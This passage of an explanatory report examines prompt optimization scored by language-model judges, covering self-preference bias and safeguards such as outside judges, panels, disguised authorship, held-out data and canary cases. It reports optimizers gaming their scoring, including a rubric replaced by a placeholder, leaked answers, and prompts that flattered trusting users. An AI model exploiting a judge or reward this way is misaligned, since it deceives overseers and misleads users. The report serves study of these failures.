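Shared habits could also help. A model might phrase instructions in the way it follows most easily, and so write better prompts for itself than another model could.

The GEPA experiments offer a partial test. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts from Qwen3 8B's search and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose by 9.0 points with these prompts and by 12.2 points with prompts from its own search. The prompts from its own search did better on five of the six benchmarks, but Qwen's prompts scored 3 points higher on HoVer.

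The 3.2-point gap is weak evidence for a same-model advantage. Given the sizes of the test sets, its standard error is roughly 2 points, before counting variation between searches. Qwen3 8B is also the weaker model, so it may write worse prompts for any responder. The prompts may also fit Qwen because the search tested them on Qwen, regardless of which model wrote them. The choice of method made at least as much difference. The prompts from Qwen's GEPA search beat those that TextGrad and MIPROv2 had produced directly for GPT-4.1 mini, which raised its score by 6.1 and 5.6 points, respectively.

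A fairer test would let each of two models write prompts for both. Write s(A, B) for the score of responder B with prompts from optimizer A. Then

same-model advantage = [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2.

Suppose model A scores 70 with its own prompts and 66 with model B's, while B scores 64 with A's prompts and 60 with its own. A does better with its own prompts, but the same-model advantage is zero because A's prompts are 4 points better for both models.

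Agrawal and colleagues report three of the four scores that this comparison needs. GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.2 with its own prompts and 62.0 with Qwen's, and Qwen scored 54.9 with its own. They don't report Qwen's score with GPT-4.1 mini's prompts. The same-model advantage would be zero if that score were about 58.0, and negative if it were higher. Even with that score, the comparison would not isolate the optimizer's effect, because the two searches also tried out their prompts on different models.

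Other results suggest that any same-model advantage is small compared with the benefit of a more capable optimizer. Singhal and colleagues got better prompts for GPT-4o from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o itself. In an example on GEPA's GitHub page, GPT-5 writes prompts for GPT-4.1 mini and raises its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 46.6% to 56.6%. GPT-4.1 mini also gained 10 points on this benchmark in the original GEPA experiments, where it apparently wrote its own prompts. The two runs are not a controlled comparison. The GitHub example was limited to 150 evaluations, and 10 points is only three problems on a 30-problem test. Still, the results provide no evidence that GPT-4.1 mini had an advantage as its own optimizer.

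The tools' documentation favours a capable reflection model over one that is similar to the responder. The GEPA guide recommends using the most capable model available for reflection, although it notes that models as small as Qwen3 4B have worked. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* describes GPT-4o reflecting for GPT-4o mini as the standard configuration. DSPy also requires users to choose a reflection model for GEPA, unlike with MIPROv2. A stronger model adds little cost, since each search in the original experiments called the reflection model only 17 to 92 times, compared with thousands of attempts by the responder.

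A capable optimizer can write prompts that suit the responder without sharing its habits, because the search tries each prompt on the responder and keeps those that work. This is why the GEPA guide recommends using a large model for reflection but running the search with the responder that the developer will deploy. An optimizer that shared the responder's habits might find a suitable prompt in fewer trials.

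## Which safeguards make the score more trustworthy?

There is no answer key for the candid but kind assistant's replies, so its developer will need a language model to do most of the scoring. Some safeguards address the judge's preferences, while others address luck in noisy scores or prompts that exploit the judge's weaknesses. A safeguard against one of these problems often does nothing about the others.

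Most of the tested remedies for self-preference were tried on pairs in which one answer came from the judge and the other from a different model. In prompt optimization, the same model normally writes both answers, so a remedy that makes a judge fairer to other models may have nothing to correct.

### A judge from another family

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the responder, because the two are then less likely to share a style or the same factual errors. There is little evidence that this changes which prompt scores highest, since most gains in the re-scoring experiments remained when the judge was changed.

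The outside judge also has to be accurate enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, a test set for judges. Less accurate judges tended to reverse their verdicts more often when the two answers swapped places (the correlation between accuracy and reversals was −0.96). Weak judges were also more biased toward padded answers. On the paper's measure of that bias, Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.547 and the much stronger MiniMax about 0.13. This bias matters in a prompt search because some prompts produce longer replies than others. Replacing a strong related judge with a weak unrelated one could therefore lead a developer to choose a worse prompt.

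The AI evaluation module for Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, enforces a version of this precaution when it optimizes an agent's system prompt. According to the module's guide, *The prompt optimizer*, the module blocks optimization if the user has configured an optimizer from the same model family as any of the judges. The user can override the block, but the module then flags every resulting prompt as a self-preference risk. But if the user configures no optimizer, the module uses the judge's own model to write the prompts and only prints a warning.

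According to the guide, the rule is needed because a judge overrates prompts written by models in its own family. The guide cites no measurements for this, and the judge scores the agent's answers, not the prompts. The search could still be distorted if the optimizer and judge favor the same kinds of text. But the rule doesn't compare the judge with the agent, so a site could pass the check while one model both writes and scores the answers.

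### Panels and rotation

A developer can also average the scores of several judges. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. The panel also showed less bias towards its own members' answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

Panels help less when their members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, then

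effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Because nine judges were worth two votes, ρ was about 0.44. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only 2.2 votes. The best single judge also matched or beat the whole panel. That result doesn't necessarily contradict Verga and colleagues, because a developer can't tell which judge is best without human labels.

The correlation also limits how much a panel can help a prompt search. The table uses the earlier example of 20 candidates, in which one judge's prompt-dependent bias had a standard deviation of 0.04 and a perfect judge would have found an improvement of 0.056.

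| Scoring | Standard deviation of the bias | Winner's real improvement | Real share of its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.040 | 0.034 | 36% |
| Five judges, biases correlated at 0.44 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 50% |
| Five judges, unrelated biases | 0.018 | 0.048 | 74% |

The middle row uses the correlation from Kohli's task, but judgments of tone could be more correlated or less. A panel of five copies of the same model would be almost useless. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of at least 0.94 among repeated votes from Qwen3 judges.

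Having every judge score every answer is expensive. *CyclicJudge* rotates them instead, so that the first answer goes to the first judge, the second to the next, and so on. This costs as much as using a single judge, and each judge's average harshness or leniency cancels out over a full cycle. For n questions with B judge calls each, and ignoring variation between questions, the variance of the average score is

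- (G + J + E) / (nB) if each call goes to a random judge,
- (K × G + E) / (nB) if all K judges score each answer,
- (G + E) / (nB) if the judges rotate.

G is the variance between answers to the same question, J the variance between judges, and E the remaining noise. Rotating judges works better than using the full panel because the same number of calls covers more answers.

The researchers tested this on MT-Bench with five models that both answered and judged. With five calls per question, using a single randomly chosen judge produced a different top model from the full data in 51% of repeated samples. This fell to 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges on each answer, and 20% with rotation. The full-data ranking came from the same five judges, so the test could not reveal an error they all shared.

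*CyclicJudge* ranked models, not prompts. If one judge scores every prompt, its general harshness cancels out. Rotating judges could still help by averaging out preferences that differ between them, provided each test message goes to the same judge under every prompt. Otherwise, a prompt could win because its hardest messages went to a lenient judge. If the responder is one of the judges, rotation dilutes its bias but doesn't remove it. The choice of judges also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

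### Disguising authorship

If judges favour text they recognize as their own, disguising it should help. Mahbub and Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a reason, then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders. The analysis included only pairs in which exactly one of the two chosen options was correct. A separate model disguised the judge's answer by replacing two words with synonyms.

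This small change made judges better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Mistral Small's accuracy on those pairs rose from 26.8% to 33.5% and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Both still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The swaps don't seem to have made the answers worse, because human raters saw no difference in quality and judges reacted less to the same swaps in other models' answers.

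Reduced self-recognition may not be the whole explanation, because Mistral Small's accuracy at identifying its own text fell by only about one percentage point across all pairs. Synonyms could also make the text less predictable to the model that wrote it, which would fit the familiarity account.

Disguising the answers more thoroughly made the judge choose its own wrong answers more often. In this test, the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both were in its own style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the judge can't tell the answers apart by style, it picks the one it agrees with. Rewording therefore can't stop a judge from favoring a wrong answer that it also believes.

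The tests did not include pairs in which both answers are disguised, which a prompt search would need. Having a third model rewrite both replies in a uniform style might reduce a judge's preference for familiar wording. For the candid but kind assistant, the rewriting could also erase the tact the judge is supposed to assess.

### Steering the judge's activations

A developer with access to a judge's internals can try to change its preference for its own output directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to these activations. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built one such vector by taking the difference between a judge's average activations on biased verdicts and on unbiased ones. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries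 with GPT-3.5's. The majority view of three other models determined whether a vote for its own summary was justified.

When the judge didn't know who had written what, steering with the vector reversed 97% of its unjustified votes for itself, but also 87% of the justified ones. If the judge voted for itself 100 times and was right 80 times, steering would correct about 19 of the 20 errors but reverse about 70 of the 80 correct votes, leaving it right about 30 times. A second vector, found by optimization, reversed fewer justified votes (47%) but also reversed half of the judge's correct votes for GPT-3.5. Training the judge on labelled examples corrected 49% of the unjustified votes and reversed 11% of the justified ones.

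A steering vector that mostly makes the judge choose against its own answers is of little use when the judge generated both answers. Steering also requires open weights, which most commercial judges don't have.

### Splitting the verdict

Changing the judge's instructions is an easier safeguard. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, by Yang and colleagues, has the judge pick the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway five specific choices than one general impression.

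The researchers tested this on four judges with strong self-preference, using pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the reduction for the other three must have averaged between 10 and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. The paper also leaves unclear how much of the effect came from splitting the verdict, because it describes the baseline both as a single choice between two answers and as separate scoring of each answer. If the baseline was separate scoring, the format changed as well.

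All of these pairs came from different models. Splitting the verdict could still be useful in a prompt search, because if the judge compares replies separately on candor and kindness, the developer can see when a new prompt has made them more candid but less kind, or the reverse. Narrow questions don't remove bias, however, and earlier results on checklists suggest that questions about communication are among the more vulnerable to it.

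A judge may also score more accurately if it writes its reasons before its score. Wahi revised the instructions of a judge that rated 54 code repositories over six rounds. Stricter definitions, rules that capped scores for known defects and requests for step-by-step checks left exact agreement with the reference scores at 43 to 46%, no better than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons first raised agreement to 51.9%. That was a gain of three repositories, from 25 to 28, in a single run, so it might be luck. Better agreement also doesn't guarantee less self-preference, which sometimes rose slightly when Yang and colleagues asked judges to explain their reasoning first.

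### Guarding against luck

Repeated measurement and held-out data address selection error, whichever model judges. By default, Drupal's module scores the current prompt and each candidate three times each, then compares the averages. A candidate must beat the current prompt by more than 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

Repeating the baseline matters as much as repeating the candidate. Suppose an unchanged prompt's average varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and a candidate is no better than the current prompt:

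| Runs of the current prompt | Runs of the candidate | Chance that the candidate clears the margin by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 3 | 4% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7% |

If the current prompt is run only once and scores low by chance, every candidate gets the same unfair advantage over it, and running the candidates more times doesn't remove that advantage.

If the developer has tested a judge on answers of known rank, the module also records the smallest quality gap that the judge ranks reliably. It warns the developer when no single answer improved by at least that much. The warning catches gains made up entirely of differences too small for the judge to rank reliably, but many small real improvements would also trigger it.

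The module can split the data into training, validation and test questions to help check whether a prompt suits only the questions used to select it. Repeated runs on the same questions can't show this. The optimizer reads failures from the training questions, and results on the validation questions determine whether a candidate wins. The optimizer can't run on the test questions, which are needed because a prompt may have won on the validation questions by luck.

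The same applies to a developer who tunes the judge. Wahi tuned one on 15 repositories until it matched the reference scores on 80% of them, but it matched them on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Engineers had scored the 15 and a model had scored the rest, so part of the drop may come from the change in scorer.

Running the whole search several times, as Lumer and colleagues did with their research agent, shows how much the result depends on chance. But picking the best run by its score is another round of selection, so the developer again needs to test the chosen prompt on data that none of the runs used.

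### Checks that can overrule the judge

Repetition doesn't help if the optimizer has found something the judge overrates. After seeing this happen in production, Wahi split the optimizer's work into four roles. One model, the critic, diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text. A second model drafts a change but can't run tests or apply its own work. A third, called the teacher, reviews the draft. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies changes under fixed rules.

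Let P be the current prompt and P′ the prompt with the proposed change. M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the teacher approves, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. Wahi's acceptance rule is then:

- apply the change only if M = 1 and T = 1;
- keep it only if R(P′) ≥ R(P).

The teacher can't overrule a failed mechanical check. These checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still specifies the same output format. The format check was added after a new prompt specified a list of findings instead of the format the scoring program required, which crashed the program even though the agent's findings were correct. In another incident, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable. The software silently substituted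 a 3 for every score, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the typical human score.

Wahi counts 13 changes that were rejected or reversed in about 50 rounds. Six lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, although the teacher had approved them. Three told the agent to read files or run commands. Two exceeded the limit on examples, apparently because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the check did. The other two involved the placeholder incident, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught, and a leak of the answers. The clearest benefit therefore came from retesting after each change, which many optimizers do anyway. Wahi didn't run the same searches without the extra checks, so their contribution is unknown.

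The rule also has a gap on open-ended tasks, where the candid but kind assistant needs it most, because R there comes from a judge. A prompt that makes replies sound candid to the judge would raise R, and the mechanical checks would stop it only if someone had anticipated that trick. The rule requires no margin of improvement, so a new prompt that is only as good as the old one passes whenever it happens to score the same or higher. The optimizer can also revise a rejected draft up to three times after seeing the teacher's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the teacher instead of improving the prompt.

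Wahi's easiest safeguard is a *canary case*, a test that no honest agent could pass. One such case, created by accident, required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that passed it must have seen the answers. A canary case can reveal leaked answers, but it doesn't detect replies tailored to the judge's preferences.

Separate roles add little to total token use. In one run on 100 contracts, the critic, optimizer and teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the prompts used about 45 million.

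### Reading the winning prompt

A developer can also read the winning prompt before using it. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this reveals in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They ran GEPA in three settings with scores that deliberately rewarded bad behaviour:

- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following it.
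- In conversations with users who held unfounded beliefs, the score rewarded agreeing with those who usually trusted AI advice and correcting those who were sceptical.
- In a word game, a language model graded answers after reading the responder's critique of its own work, so admitting a flaw could cost points.

The researchers also trained models on the same scores and compared them with prompts that exploited the score about as often. Most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the strategy openly, while the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it less consistently. One prompt for the second setting told the responder to look for signs of "blind trust" in the user's history and, if it found them, to confirm the user's suspicion as true.

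Another model then deleted the passages that described the exploit. The score used for optimization generally fell, exploitation became less common, and performance on the intended task improved. The remaining text evidently contained useful advice.

Deletion did not always remove the behaviour completely. A leftover instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the responder support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The researchers also knew which exploit each score rewarded, whereas a developer would have to find it. GEPA scored lower than training in two of the three settings, so it may have missed strategies that are hard to put into words.

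When a model judges itself, the most important limit is that a prompt need not mention what the responder already does. In an early version of the word game, the responder often left out the self-critique before any optimization, so the prompt didn't need to tell it to. Similarly, if the responder flatters by habit and the judge likes flattery, the winning prompt may contain nothing suspicious, and the problem would be visible only in the replies.

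### A protocol for the candid but kind assistant

The following plan combines these safeguards. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the combination as a whole.

Before the search, the developer collects 400 messages. The optimizer may read 100 of them, the developer uses another 100 to choose the winning prompt, and the other 200 stay sealed. Messages about the same story or business plan go into the same group. For each message, a person writes down the most serious weakness in the user's work or plan. Some messages should contain good work with no serious weakness, or the search could favour prompts that lead the model to report faults that aren't there.

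The search uses a judge from a different company than the responder. The judge receives the user's message, the recorded weakness and two replies, but not the prompts. Each comparison is a fresh call because a shared history inflated scores in the essay experiment. The judge first picks the reply that is more candid about the weakness, then the kinder one, and it compares each pair in both orders.

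People then check the judge on 100 pairs of replies. The responder writes all of them, under different prompts, because agreement on answers from different models would be weak evidence that the judge can do this task. The developer adds some decoys, such as a reply that opens with "I'll be honest with you" but never mentions the story's flat ending. If the judge often prefers decoys to plain, accurate replies, the developer needs another judge before starting.

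During the search, the optimizer receives the judge's comments on both questions, since itemized feedback seems to help, but it can't apply its own changes. Code rejects any prompt that copies ten or more consecutive words from a test message, prescribes a fixed opening phrase or exceeds a length limit. A candidate replaces the current prompt only if it wins by a set margin over three runs of each prompt and doesn't lose on either candour or kindness.

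Before the final test, someone who didn't design the search reads the winning prompt. If a line looks like an appeal to the judge, the developer deletes it and reruns the validation messages. If the judge's score then falls, the developer restores the line only if people also find the replies worse.

In the final test, the responder answers the 200 sealed messages under both the original prompt and the winning one. The judge from the search compares the replies, and so does a judge from a third company that played no part in the search. Three people also compare each pair without knowing which prompt produced which reply. At three minutes per comparison, this takes them 30 hours in total. Because people can like flattery too, they first check whether each reply names the recorded weakness and only then choose the better one.

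With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the human result is about 7 percentage points, so the new prompt needs to win at least 57% of the pairs to show an improvement. The table gives three possible results, each as the share of pairs the new prompt won.

| Judge from the search | Outside judge | People | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 65% | 62% | Deploy, if no stopping rule below applies |
| 71% | 53% | 52% | Keep the original prompt. The search probably exploited its own judge's taste. |
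| 70% | 68% | 51% | Keep the original prompt. Both judges seem to reward something that people don't value. |

The developer should not deploy the new prompt, even if people prefer it overall, if its replies mention the recorded weakness less often than the original prompt's did or if any reply could do serious harm. For example, a reply could do serious harm by encouraging the woman with the café to commit her savings without mentioning the two cafés that closed. The developer can revise a prompt that fails, but must use new sealed messages for the next final test because the old ones have now influenced the choice of prompt.
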